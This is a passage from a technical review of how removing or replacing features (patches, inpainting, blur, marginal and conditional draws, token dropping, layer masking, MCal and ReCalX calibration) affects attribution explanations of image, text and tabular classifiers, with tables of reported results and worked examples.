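Inpainting avoids these visible edges, but it can put the removed object back. When a grey square covered part of the freight car, the probability fell from 0.832 to 0.391. When the inpainter filled the same gap, it completed the car, and the probability fell less. An analyst would learn little from this about whether the classifier needed that part of the car, because the inpainter had restored it. The photograph of the owner holding the dog is even harder. With the dog removed, the owner's arms curl around an empty space where the most plausible thing to paint is a dog, and a better inpainter would be more likely to paint one.

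The small change in output is correct if the analyst wants to know what information remains in the picture, because the arms suggest a dog, but it is misleading if the analyst wants to know whether the classifier uses the dog's pixels.

### When an algorithm chooses what to remove

A poor replacement does more damage when software searches for the region whose removal has the greatest effect. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, introduced learned masks, which are optimised to find a small region whose removal sharply lowers the class score. They tried a constant colour, noise and blur as replacements, and found that the search tended to produce patterns that caused recognition errors without hiding the object. In one picture, the mask should have removed a pole, but with a constant colour it added sharp artificial edges to the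 sky, which were enough to stop the network recognising the picture.

Fong and Vedaldi report that constant colours and noise cause this more easily than blur, because they can create sharp contrasts. Blur is therefore safer here, even though it leaks the most in the bird test. They also guarded against the problem by learning a coarse mask of 28 × 28 cells, penalising rough masks, and shifting the picture by a few random pixels during the search so that no mask could depend on exact alignment.

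They then checked whether the masks had found important regions or only good places to blur. They simplified the masks for 5,000 images into on-or-off shapes and filled the shapes with each of the three replacements in turn. The network's score fell quickly with all three. Any analyst can use this check to guard against a result that depends on one replacement, but it could miss an error caused by the outline that all three leave.

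One mask also revealed a possible flaw in the training data. In a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", it covered the spoon instead of the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi covered each by hand and confirmed that covering the spoon lowered the score more than covering the jar did. The training pictures for that class appeared to contain more spoons than jars.

### Whether painted-in images give better explanations

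Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, made the case for generative in-filling from a definition. If the classifier can't see region r, its output should be the average over everything that could plausibly be there:

p(class | rest of image) = average of p(class | r, rest of image), with r drawn from p(r | rest of image).

This is conditional removal, with the image generator approximating the distribution of the removed pixels given the rest of the image. FIDO looks for the smallest region that preserves the classification when the generator fills in everything else. The researchers ran it on 50,000 photographs with six ways of filling the gap and scored the highlighted regions on two measures.

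| In-filling | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| average colour of the data set | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| random colours | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| average of nearby visible pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| variational autoencoder (an image generator) | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| adversarial network (a stronger generator) | 57.0% | −0.021 |

Lower is better for both localisation error and the saliency metric. Localisation error is the share of images in which a box around the highlighted pixels doesn't match the box a person drew around the object. For the saliency metric, the software crops the image to the highlighted box, enlarges the crop and classifies it. The score is the logarithm of the box's share of the image (counted as at least 5%) minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class, so it is low when the crop is small and the classifier still recognises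 the object.

The strongest generator came first on one measure and last on the other, localisation, where its error was even higher than the 46.9% from always drawing a box in the middle of the picture. Chang and colleagues explain that it highlights only the few pixels the classifier needs, while people draw boxes around whole objects. This is a fair objection to the measure. In one photograph of a fish, FIDO highlighted the net around it, which would be scored as an error against a box drawn around the fish, even if the classifier did rely on the net.

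In a simpler experiment, which is better evidence about the replacements, they deleted random pixels from 1,000 photographs and filled the gaps. Deleting random pixels shouldn't remove the object. The classifier gave the correct class a much higher probability when a generative model filled the gaps than when the filling was the average colour, a blur or random colours, which means much of the drop with the cruder methods came from the filling.

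Agarwal and Nguyen changed three existing methods to fill in removed features with an inpainter, and left the rest of each method nearly unchanged. Their deletion test sets pixels to zero step by step, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and measures the area under the curve of the falling class probability.

| Method | Localisation error: usual filling | Localisation error: inpainted | Deletion test: usual filling | Deletion test: inpainted |
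|---|---|---|---|---|
| occlusion | 41.9% | 38.95% | 0.200 | 0.177 |
| LIME | 28.05% | 26.55% | 0.136 | 0.117 |
| learned masks | 24.4% | 24.03% | 0.153 | 0.131 |

Every figure improved, most of them modestly. Random scores would get 0.208 on the deletion test. That test also removes features and puts a crude replacement in their place, so it can't show which replacement is right. Inpainting also made LIME's results more consistent across random seeds overall, although grey patches were more consistent for birds and medium-sized objects.

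The two papers differ on which part of the image the generator should fill in. Chang and colleagues keep the important region and fill in its surroundings. They found that searching for a region to delete gave messier maps, perhaps because the search can easily lower one class's score by raising any of the other 999. Agarwal and Nguyen delete the object and fill the hole with background, which is what their inpainter was trained to do. When they used it to fill in the background around a bird, it added feathers and beaks. Anyone who keeps only one region and inpaints the rest should therefore look at the filled images before trusting the result.

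Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as its generator. If the generator never produces a certain kind of background, the attribution will reflect that gap, and the analyst may blame the classifier. Realism may not be the right aim, either. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) studies the related question of how an image would have to change for the classifier to choose another class. It argues that the most informative image for an audit is one close to the original that the classifier assigns to the other class, whether or not it is the most realistic, and it builds such images without a generator.

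### Replacements in tables

Haug and colleagues compared six baselines on five data sets: sensor readings, card fraud, crime in US communities, spam, and the COMPAS records of defendants. They used each baseline with four attribution methods, including integrated gradients and Kernel SHAP. They scored each attribution with a top-k ablation test, using random noise as the replacement and recording how far the model's F1 score fell. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.)

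Haug and colleagues found that no baseline was best everywhere. A constant, a blurred record, the original record plus Gaussian noise, and an average over training examples all generally did well. Drawing each value uniformly from the column's valid range and using the record farthest from the one under study both often failed to beat a random baseline. These two methods can produce values unlike the real data, and the researchers suggest that attributions improve as the baseline gets closer to the data's distribution. They left a detailed test of this idea for later.

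A simpler reason why the constant did well is that Haug and colleagues had rescaled every continuous column to have an average of zero. If their constant was zero, as in their description of the method, it stood for an average record, so the result is little evidence about using zero in a table that has not been rescaled. Blur did almost exactly as well as the constant, which makes sense because it pulled every value in a record towards the same number. Columns have no natural neighbours, so the researchers blurred each record under 1,000 random column orders and averaged the results.

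### Marginal or conditional: a model that ignores one of its inputs

Nearly all the replacements above are attempts to approximate one of two ideal operations, the marginal draw and the conditional draw. Researchers disagree about which is right, and an example from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, shows why. A model takes two inputs and computes f = x₁. In the data, x₂ is always a copy of x₁, and both are 0 half the time and 1 half the time. This is the case of features A and B from the discussion of SHAP, and the scores come from the following outputs for the input (1, 1):

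| Features kept | Marginal f(S) | Conditional f(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only in the row where the analyst keeps just x₂ = 1. A marginal draw sets x₁ to 0 or 1 at random, and the average output is 0.5. Because x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, a conditional draw always sets x₁ to 1, and the output is 1.

In the marginal column, x₁ adds 0.5 whether it comes first or second, and x₂ adds nothing, so the Shapley scores are 0.5 and 0. In the conditional column, whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each scores 0.25.

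**The case for marginal removal.** Janzing and colleagues object that the conditional version gives credit to an input the model ignores. The Shapley value's dummy property then fails for the model itself, though it still holds for the table of f(S), because adding x₂ to the empty set changes f(S) from 0.5 to 1 in the conditional column.

Their positive argument is causal. They separate a person's real characteristics from the numbers that somebody enters into the model. In the real world, income and spending may rise together, but an analyst can type in a different income and leave spending alone. The inputs are the causes of the output, and the effect of setting some of them is

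average output when the kept features are set to x_S = average of f(x_S, other features), with the other features drawn from their usual joint distribution.

The marginal version breaks the link between the kept and the removed features but preserves the links among the removed ones. It requires no knowledge of how income and spending affect each other. The original justification for SHAP used the conditional version, which the software approximated with the marginal one because that was easier to calculate. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the marginal version is the right quantity and that attempts to improve the approximation are mistaken.

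**The case for conditional removal.** Marginal draws create inputs that never occur. In the example they include (0, 1) and (1, 0), although x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) defends conditional removal because it keeps the inputs realistic. The objection matters little for f = x₁, which behaves sensibly everywhere, but consider

f = x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂).

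On every real input x₁ − x₂ is zero, so this model gives the same outputs as f = x₁, and no one could tell the two apart using training data of this kind. But at (1, 0) and (0, 1) it outputs 11 and −10. The marginal Shapley scores at (1, 1) become 5.5 for x₁ and −5 for x₂, although the model outputs only 0 or 1 on real inputs. The conditional scores are still 0.25 each. Someone who cares about the model's behaviour on real cases would find the marginal scores absurd. A developer might still find them useful, because they reveal what would happen if x₁ and x₂ differed in a faulty record.

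Covert and colleagues also argue that conditional removal is the only kind consistent with the standard axioms of probability. Suppose the model's output is the probability of some event. Anyone who knows that x₂ = 1 can infer that x₁ = 1, so the probability of the event given x₂ = 1 is 1, and the marginal figure of 0.5 is wrong. This argument is convincing if f(S) is meant to be the best prediction from partial information, but it doesn't refute Janzing and colleagues, who define f(S) as the result of setting inputs by hand.

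Conditional removal is also much harder to do. In a table with dozens of columns, there may be no other record that matches the kept values exactly, so analysts have to estimate the distribution of the removed values given the kept ones with a second model, such as a normal distribution or an autoencoder. Errors in that model affect the scores. *Manifold-based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation* (2024) uses an image generator as this second model for radar images, because treating features as independent can give misleading explanations.

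### Letting the purpose decide

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither version is right in general. They call marginal scores true to the model and conditional scores true to the data. For a linear model, the marginal score of a feature is its coefficient times its distance from the mean, β(x − μ), regardless of the other features. Conditional scores share credit between correlated features. Take f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), where every feature has mean 0 and variance 1. The marginal scores are 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ are jointly normal with correlation ρ, and x₁ is independent of both, the conditional scores of x₂ and x₃ are 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2, and both approach 2.5 as ρ approaches 1.

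Chen and colleagues' first example with real data is a model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, using survey data on 25,535 people. They left body mass index (BMI) out of the model. Marginal removal gives BMI a score of zero, while conditional removal gives it a nonzero score because it is correlated with features the model does use. They note that an auditor looking for hidden reliance on a sensitive attribute could also find features that stand in for it by simply checking correlations.

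They then tested each version on a task that suited it. For loans, they trained a logistic regression to predict default and set each applicant's highest-ranked features to their averages, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. That was close to guaranteed, because β(x − μ) is exactly how much the log-odds fall when a feature moves to its average. The test confirms that marginal scores describe changes to the model's inputs, but it doesn't show that a real applicant could change one feature without affecting the others.

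In a biology example, researchers used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. If it picked the wrong one, marginal removal would give the true cause a score of zero. Conditional removal splits the credit among correlated genes, and its ranking recovered more of the 40. Switching to an elastic net has a similar benefit, because it spreads its coefficients over correlated genes and so makes marginal scores more useful for finding the true causes.

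Chen and colleagues think being true to the model is best for most uses of explanation, including most debugging. Some later work treats the choice as something to test. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) runs its check for unequal treatment with both versions, on four prediction tasks from US census data.

The other replacements also correspond to particular questions, some of them narrower than analysts may intend:

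| Replacement | Question that the comparison answers |
|---|---|
| fixed value | How would the output change if this feature had exactly this value? |
| blur | Does the model need the fine detail in this region? |
| noise | Does the output survive if this region is random texture? |
| marginal draw | How does the output depend on this input when the others don't move with it? |
| conditional draw | What does this feature add to what the remaining features already reveal? |
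| generative in-filling | What would the output be if this region showed something else that fits the scene? |

A bank should replace postcodes with marginal draws to test whether its loan model uses the postcode column, and with conditional draws to test whether the other columns already contain the postcode's information.

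## Errors caused by the removal itself, and ways to reduce them

Missingness bias is a systematic distortion of a model's outputs caused by how features are removed, not by the loss of their information. Because the distortion always favours the same few classes, it doesn't average out over the thousand ablated images that LIME uses, as random error largely would, and it ends up in the attribution.

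Agarwal and Nguyen's classifier misclassified photographs with grey patches as puzzles and mazes, an early sign that removing features can itself cause errors. Jain and colleagues measured this effect in detail and examined how it affects LIME.

### Black patches and the label "crossword puzzle"

Jain and colleagues compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 26 million parameters, with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size (22 million). ViT-S cuts an image into patches and processes them as a set, so it can run on an incomplete image. Both networks had learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. Jain and colleagues tested them on every fifth photograph in ImageNet's validation set, 10,000 in total.

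Each photograph was a 14 × 14 grid of patches, each 16 × 16 pixels. The researchers removed patches one after another, painting them black for the ResNet and leaving them out for the transformer. They did this in random order, from most to least important, and from least to most important. They ranked the patches using a gradient map from a ResNet-50, and describe this ranking as only a rough guide.

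In one example, the ResNet classified a photograph of a flatworm as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were black. The transformer classified it as "flatworm" or "sea slug". "Crossword puzzle" is an understandable label for a picture covered in scattered black squares, but it describes the squares rather than the animal.

To see whether this was typical, the researchers first counted how often each network named each class, and summarised the counts by their entropy:

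H = −(sum of p(c) × log p(c) over all classes c),

where p(c) is the share of images that the network assigns to class c. If all 1,000 classes come up equally often, H is about 6.9. If every image gets the label "crossword puzzle", H is 0. With half the patches black, the ResNet's answers piled up on a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, and the entropy fell steeply. The transformer's answers stayed spread almost evenly over the classes.

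The ResNet's predicted label changed quickly even when the least important patches were removed first, while the transformer often kept its label after losing large parts of the image.

A changed label can still be reasonable, such as "sea slug" for a flatworm. The third measurement therefore used WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, to score how similar each new label was to the original. Once a quarter of the image was black, the ResNet's new labels were barely related to the originals, while the transformer's were still related.

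The transformer's results show that the remaining patches usually contained enough evidence to classify the image. They don't quite prove that the black patches caused the ResNet's errors, because the two networks may rely on different parts of a photograph. Later work tested this more directly by using the same network and removing the same pixels in a different way.

### Other replacements and networks

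The comparison also changes both the type of network and the method of removal. To separate their effects, Jain and colleagues ran the transformer on images with black patches too. The transformer was still much less affected than the ResNet, so much of the advantage comes from the transformer itself. Leaving the patches out reduced the bias further.

The bias found in ResNet-50 also appeared in other convolutional networks, including a smaller ResNet, two older designs (Inception v3 and VGG-16) and a ResNet trained to resist adversarial changes to its input. Replacing black with the average colour of the data, or with a random colour for each image or each pixel, made little difference. The bias persisted with superpixels and with other patch sizes, though it was weaker for very large patches, which look less like a puzzle.

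Blur also produced a weaker bias, perhaps partly because it removes less information. The researchers could still roughly guess a photograph's label after blurring the whole image.

In another experiment, similar to the example of the photograph of the dog and its owner, the researchers removed the people from 21,634 pictures in MS-COCO, a collection in which each picture can have several labels. They then checked whether each network still listed the same other objects. The transformer's lists changed less than the ResNet's, which fits the other results. A change isn't always an error, though, because a person's posture can be real evidence for a half-hidden skateboard.

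### How the bias affects LIME

If black patches push a classifier towards "crossword puzzle", patches of another colour may push it towards a different class. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight replacement colours, setting red, green and blue each to its minimum or maximum. They then measured how much the lists of highest-scoring patches overlapped for all 28 pairs of colours. For the ResNet, the lists overlapped little more than random lists would, so an analyst who changed the colour would have seen an almost unrelated explanation of the same prediction.

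Agreement was perfect for the transformer with patches left out, but only because the calculation uses no colour. Leaving patches out removes one arbitrary choice, but it does not show that the explanation is right.

The researchers then used the top-k ablation test. For each network they compared four rankings of the patches:

- LIME's ranking for that network
- LIME's ranking for a network of the same design, trained from a different random start
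- LIME's ranking for the other type of network
- a random ranking

On the ResNet, removing the top patches changed the label at about the same rate under all four rankings. On the transformer, removing patches by its own ranking changed labels fastest, followed by its twin's ranking, while the ResNet's ranking and the random one had little effect. Learned masks (Fong and Vedaldi's method) also did no better than random on the ResNet.

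LIME's explanations of the ResNet may still have had some value. The test blacks out the top-ranked patches, so it has the same bias as LIME. If blacking out almost any 20 patches changes the label, a perfect ranking would look no better than a random one. The experiment shows that the combination of LIME and this test fails on this network, but not how much each contributes to the failure.

### Retraining on ablated inputs

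The most direct remedy is to train the network on images with blacked-out patches. Jain and colleagues retrained both networks on images with a random half of the patches blacked out. The ResNet's predictions then stayed the same until many more patches had been removed, and its own LIME ranking beat the other three in the top-k ablation test. Retraining changed the transformer's behavior little.

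Training a ResNet-50 took about 20 hours on four graphics processors, which many developers could afford. The greater drawback is that retraining produces a different network from the one under study. For example, the original wolf classifier relied on the snow behind the animals. If random patches often hide the snow during retraining, the new classifier may learn to use the animal's face as well. An explanation of its predictions would then include a feature the original never used, and the analyst could miss the original's reliance on snow. This doesn't matter if the developer replaces the original with the retrained model.

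Training also prepares a network mainly for the replacement it has seen. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) tested EfficientNet, a convolutional network that had seen grey patches in training. They replaced image patches with grey or black ones in random order and measured the area under the accuracy curve, where 1 would mean perfect accuracy throughout. EfficientNet scored 0.661 with grey patches and 0.252 with black ones.

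### Token dropping

Leaving patches out of a transformer is called token dropping. A vision transformer turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that describes the patch's content and its position. Each layer then updates every token with a weighted average over the whole set:

new value of token i = sum over tokens j of a(i, j) × v(j).

v(j) is what token j contributes, and the weights a(i, j) add up to 1 for each i. A black patch still has a token, so it still contributes to the average. If the analyst deletes the token before the first layer, the sum has fewer terms, and the weights of the remaining tokens add up to 1. Those tokens keep their original positions, so the network doesn't treat patches on either side of a gap as neighbours.

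Dropping tokens needs no retraining and no replacement colour, but it works only for transformers and can remove only whole tokens. When the region to be removed covers part of a patch, Jain and colleagues drop the entire token, so they remove slightly more than requested. Learned masks can't use this method because the search for a mask relies on fading features gradually, and a token can't be partly removed.

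A transformer trained only on complete images has also never processed an incomplete set of tokens. The small difference between the original and retrained transformers suggests that this did little harm on ImageNet. A network could still extract information from the shape of the gap, because the positions of the remaining tokens reveal which are missing.

### Masking every layer of a convolutional network

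Balasubramanian and Feizi adapted the idea to convolutional networks, which can't skip a pixel. Their method, layer masking, carries the mask through the network along with the image. At each convolutional or pooling layer, the software takes these steps:

1. Set every absent cell to zero.
2. Fill a band of absent cells along the edge of the gap with the average of their present neighbours. The band is at least as wide as the layer's filter.
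3. Apply the layer as usual.
4. Update the mask. An output cell counts as present if at least one of the input cells it depends on was present.

Most of these networks average each internal feature over the whole image just before the final classification, but layer masking averages only over the cells that are present.

The second step prevents false edges. Suppose a row of pixels has the values 100 and 110, followed by a gap. If the gap is black, an edge-detecting filter that subtracts each pixel from the one before it gives 110 − 0 = 110 at the border, a strong response to an edge that was not in the photograph. If the first missing pixel instead takes the value 110 from its neighbour, the filter gives 0. Averaged over several ways of choosing and ordering the regions, the area under ResNet-50's accuracy curve was 0.560 with this filling, 0.450 with zeros in the gap at every layer, and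 0.440 with plain grey patches.

The full results for ResNet-50 provide the cleaner test of missingness bias, because the network's weights and the removed pixels are the same in every row:

| Removal | Random patches | Most important patches first | Random superpixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| black | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.347 |
| grey | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.418 |
| layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.542 |

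Each figure is the area under the accuracy curve, so higher is better. Under layer masking, the network still classified more than 70% of images correctly with half of their patches removed at random. The remaining patches therefore held enough information to classify most images, and most of the accuracy lost with black patches was due to the black pixels rather than the missing information.

The first two columns also show this. Blacking out random patches hurt accuracy more than blacking out the most important ones. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that scattered black squares look like a maze, whereas the important patches lie close together and form a single dark shape. With layer masking, removing the most important patches hurt accuracy more than removing random ones, as one would expect.

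Layer masking also made LIME better at finding the patches that mattered to the model. The researchers ran LIME with each removal method on 512 images, then covered the 20 highest-scoring patches in each image with grey. Accuracy fell to 0.701 when LIME had used black patches, 0.609 with grey patches and 0.334 with layer masking. Because the test also used grey, it should if anything have favoured the grey version of LIME, which makes the result more convincing.

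### When the shape of the gap gives the answer away

As with the bird-shaped grey patches, the outline of a gap can reveal what the analyst removed. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested how much networks use these outlines. They covered the object in each photograph with a mask of exactly its shape, then cut the same mask into quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner. The broken mask covers the same number of pixels but has no useful shape. If a network does nearly as well with the object covered as with the broken mask, it may be using the outline.

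Layer masking gave the lowest average accuracy with the object covered and the highest with the broken mask, so ResNet-50 relied least on the outline under that method. Black and grey patches revealed the class most for objects such as sunglasses and obelisks, which have distinctive outlines and are close to the patch in colour. An analyst who saw the network still predict "sunglasses" with the object covered would overestimate how much it relies on the face and the background.

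Removal can also cause the opposite error, making the analyst underestimate how much the network uses the background. With a prairie grouse blacked out, the network often predicted "black grouse", another bird. The background may have been good evidence for the right answer, but the black patch shifted the prediction to a different one.

Layer masking isn't always the best choice. Networks that had seen grey patches in training did better with plain grey:

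| Network | Grey patches in training | Grey | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | no | 0.240 | 0.577 |
| DenseNet | no | 0.256 | 0.477 |
| ResNet-50 | yes | 0.723 | 0.605 |
| MobileNet-v3 | yes | 0.621 | 0.605 |
| EfficientNet | yes | 0.661 | 0.561 |

These figures are again areas under the accuracy curve for random patches. Even in the networks trained with grey masking, outlines still helped with a few classes, such as sunglasses and megaliths, so Balasubramanian and Feizi recommend choosing the method to suit the network and the image. Layer masking also requires rewriting every layer of the network, which is impossible if the analyst can reach the model only through a company's interface.

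### MCal corrects the logits

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) proposes a remedy that doesn't change the model's internals. Its main example is a vision transformer that detects tumours in brain scans. The model classified a complete scan as "tumour", and did the same for a scan reduced to part of the relevant region. But when black patches covered irrelevant regions and left the tumour visible, it classified the scan as "healthy". Across many scans the errors tended towards "healthy", even when the patches avoided the centre of the image, where a tumour was most likely to be. Sridhar and colleagues also warn that someone could deliberately build a model that makes ablation-based explanations misleading.

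Their method, MCal, takes the logits z that the model gives for an ablated input and replaces them with

R(z) = Wz + b.

For a model with m classes, W is an m × m matrix and b is a list of m numbers. Suppose an ablated scan gets a logit of 2 for "healthy" and 0 for "tumour". If black patches usually lower the "tumour" logit by about 3, a correction that adds 3 to it raises it above the "healthy" logit, and the predicted label changes to "tumour".

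To find W and b, the software makes ablated copies of many inputs and runs the original model on both versions. It then adjusts W and b to minimise the average of

−log(probability that the corrected output on the ablated copy gives to the class predicted on the complete input).

The original model's weights stay fixed. With four classes there are only 20 numbers to fit, which took at most five seconds in the researchers' tests. With 1,000 classes there are 1,001,000, and a full table W can overfit. The researchers suggest penalising large values in W or replacing it with one multiplier per class. They also recommend fitting a separate correction for each ablation rate (the share of features removed), because the bias usually depends on it.

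The quantity being minimised is convex, so the software can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. More than one solution can fit equally well, though, because adding the same row of numbers to every row of W shifts all of an input's logits equally and leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Sridhar and colleagues' claim that fitting always leads to the same solution is therefore too strong. Since equally good corrections can produce different logits, LIME should explain the corrected probabilities rather than the corrected logits.

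### Results on eight medical datasets

Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on three collections of medical images, two sets of medical exam questions and three tables of patient data. The models were a vision transformer, the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Their measure of missingness bias is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

sum over classes c of p(c) × log(p(c)/q(c)),

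where p(c) is the share of ablated inputs that the model assigns to class c and q(c) is the share of complete inputs. It is zero when the two sets of shares are identical. They credit it to Jain and colleagues, who reported class entropy instead. The two are closely related, since the divergence equals log K − H when the model assigns complete inputs equally to K classes.

| Dataset | Original model | Other replacement | Retrained | Built-in support | MCal |
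|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.0074 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.027 | 0.150 | 0.0088 |
| BreakHis (breast tissue) | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.022 | 0.154 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA (exam questions) | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.0009 |
| MedMCQA (exam questions) | 0.189 | 0.259 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.0090 |
| PhysioNet (patient data) | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.0056 | 0.081 | 0.0050 |
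| Breast Cancer (patient data) | 0.102 | 0.144 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | 0.00002 |
| CTG (fetal monitoring) | 0.106 | 0.070 | 0.0066 | 0.285 | 0.0034 |

MCal scored lowest on seven of the eight datasets. On the brain scans, retraining did about eleven times better, and on PhysioNet the two were nearly level. The comparison favours MCal because it had a separate correction for each ablation rate, while retraining produced one model for all of them. With a single correction for all rates, MCal usually did worse than retraining.

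"Built-in support" means that the model received the removed features as missing rather than with replacement values. On two of the patient tables this more than doubled the score, possibly because XGBoost learns which branch to follow for a missing value from gaps in its training data, and cannot learn this from complete data. The vision transformer used an attention mask, which has much the same effect as dropping tokens. Its score was slightly worse than with black patches on the brain scans and only slightly better on the other two image collections, so the large benefit of token dropping on ImageNet did not carry over.

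Small differences in the table deserve little weight. According to the paper, both the original procedure and the "other replacement" fill in the column's mean for patient data, yet they score 0.102 and 0.144 on Breast Cancer.

MCal also appeared to improve explanations of the brain-scan model. In keep-only tests of LIME's and SHAP's rankings, the corrected model stayed closer to its original confidence than the uncorrected model did. But MCal trains the model to give its original answer on ablated inputs, so this result could improve even if the rankings were no better. The comparison doesn't include a random ranking, which would have helped separate the effect of this training from any improvement in the rankings.

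### Problems with MCal's measure and target

Two further objections follow from the definitions, though neither Sridhar and colleagues nor the other papers discussed here raise them. The first is that a perfect predictor can get a bad score on the measure. Suppose there are two equally common classes and every feature is absent. An ideal predictor would give each class a probability of 0.5, but the measure looks only at the class that the model names. All the inputs are now identical, so a deterministic model names the same class every time, and the score is

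1 × log(1/0.5) = log 2 ≈ 0.69.

The experiments removed at most 15/16 of an image, so some evidence always remained. But even a good model will often predict the most common class when very little of the image is left, and the measure counts this as bias.

Averaging the model's probabilities instead of counting its labels would solve this problem, because the ideal predictor would then score 0. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) provides some support for this change. Its analysis implies that when all features are removed, the ideal model gives each class a probability equal to its share of the data.

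A score of zero doesn't prove that a model behaves well, either. If ablation made a model classify every tumour as healthy and every healthy scan as a tumour, and the two classes were equally common, their shares of the predictions would not change and the score would be zero.

The second objection is that MCal uses the prediction on the complete input as the correct target for the ablated input, although the ablation may have removed the evidence for that prediction. Suppose that 80 of 100 scans show a tumour, and that random patches completely hide it in 40 of those 80. The original model has no missingness bias and predicts "tumour" when one is visible and "healthy" otherwise.

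MCal sees 60 ablated scans with "healthy" logits. In 40 of these, the model had answered "tumour" on the complete scan, so the best correction gives "tumour" a probability of 40/60, or about 0.67. The label changes for all 60:

| | Complete scans | Ablated, original model | Ablated, with MCal |
|---|---|---|---|
| labelled "tumour" | 80 | 40 | 100 |
| labelled "healthy" | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| divergence from complete scans | 0 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
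| correct labels | 100 | 60 | 80 |

MCal has improved the model on both the measure and accuracy. But an analyst who covers the tumour in one of these scans would now find that the label is still "tumour", and might conclude that the model doesn't rely on the tumour. If tumours were rarer, covering the tumour would change the label, but the predicted probability of a tumour would still fall less than in the original model.

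The figure of 0.67 can reasonably be read as an estimate of the model's output for the complete scan, given what is still visible. Conditional draws are used to estimate something similar. The figure doesn't show whether the model uses the tumour's pixels.

This example assumes an unbiased model and an ablation that removes only irrelevant features, which makes the clean prediction a good target. The model in the brain-scan experiment, however, made real errors when the tumour was visible. Random patches can also cover relevant features, so MCal can't separate errors it should correct from losses of evidence it should leave alone. An analyst using MCal could deliberately cover the relevant region and check that the corrected output still changes.

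### Correcting the confidence but not the label

Decker and colleagues also adjust the model's outputs without changing its weights, but they try to correct its calibration, which often breaks down on ablated inputs. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Their method, ReCalX, divides all the logits by a temperature T before softmax. A T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and a T below 1 pushes them apart. They divide the share of features removed into ten ranges and choose a separate T for each, using ablated inputs with known labels.

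The method reduced calibration error, measured by another KL divergence, which compares the model's probabilities with how often each class is correct. With parts of ImageNet photographs replaced by zeros, the largest error across ablation levels fell from 0.418 to 0.013 for a ResNet-50, and from 0.262 to 0.008 for a vision transformer. A single temperature fitted to complete images raised the transformer's error to 0.306, so calibrating a model on ordinary inputs doesn't ensure that it is calibrated on ablated ones.

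A theorem in the paper explains why this matters. Define the predictive power of a set of features S as the average loss when nothing is present minus the average loss when S is present. For the usual training loss, −log(probability given to the true class), it equals

A + B − C.

A is the divergence between the class shares in the data and the model's output with no features present. B is the information the model's outputs on the feature set S contain about the true label, and C is the calibration error on S. A poor output for empty inputs makes A large, so every set of features looks more useful than it is, while poor calibration on S makes C large, so S looks less useful than it is.

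A second theorem, about explanations of single predictions, says much less. It bounds the average squared difference between the actual scores and those of a perfectly calibrated model by

2 × (largest calibration error) + √(8 log(1/δ)),

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95% confidence, the second term alone is about 4.9. The Shapley values of a probability lie between −1 and 1, so the average squared difference can never exceed 4, and the bound rules nothing out.

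The experiments are better evidence than this bound. On a tabular electricity dataset, removing the three features with the highest Shapley values and retraining the model raised its loss by 33% when the values were computed with ReCalX, and by 24% when they were computed without it. ReCalX also made LIME and Kernel SHAP give more similar explanations for nearly identical images on all four image networks tested.

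ReCalX and MCal are not interchangeable. ReCalX divides all the logits by the same positive number, which never changes which logit is largest. It therefore can't correct a wrong "healthy" to "tumour", or change MCal's measure, which depends only on the predicted labels. On the Breast Cancer data, Sridhar and colleagues found the same score of 0.102 before and after ordinary temperature scaling.

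This limit also makes ReCalX less likely to hide a real loss of evidence. In the example with 100 scans, the model labels 60 of the ablated scans correctly. If it is equally confident about all 100, ReCalX lowers that confidence to about 0.6, and a scan with its tumour covered keeps the label "healthy". The probability of "tumour" still falls less than it should, to 0.4 instead of nearly 0.

Both methods introduce an error when they use a different correction for each ablation level. Suppose a model's logits are 2 and 0, and removing a feature it ignores leaves them unchanged. If that removal moves the input from a level with temperature T = 1 to one with T = 2, the probability of the leading class drops from 0.88 to 0.73, and the ignored feature appears to matter. An analyst can avoid this by comparing ablated inputs that lack the same number of features, such as one without the dog's head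 and another without an equally large piece of the background.

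## Removing words, sentences and documents from text

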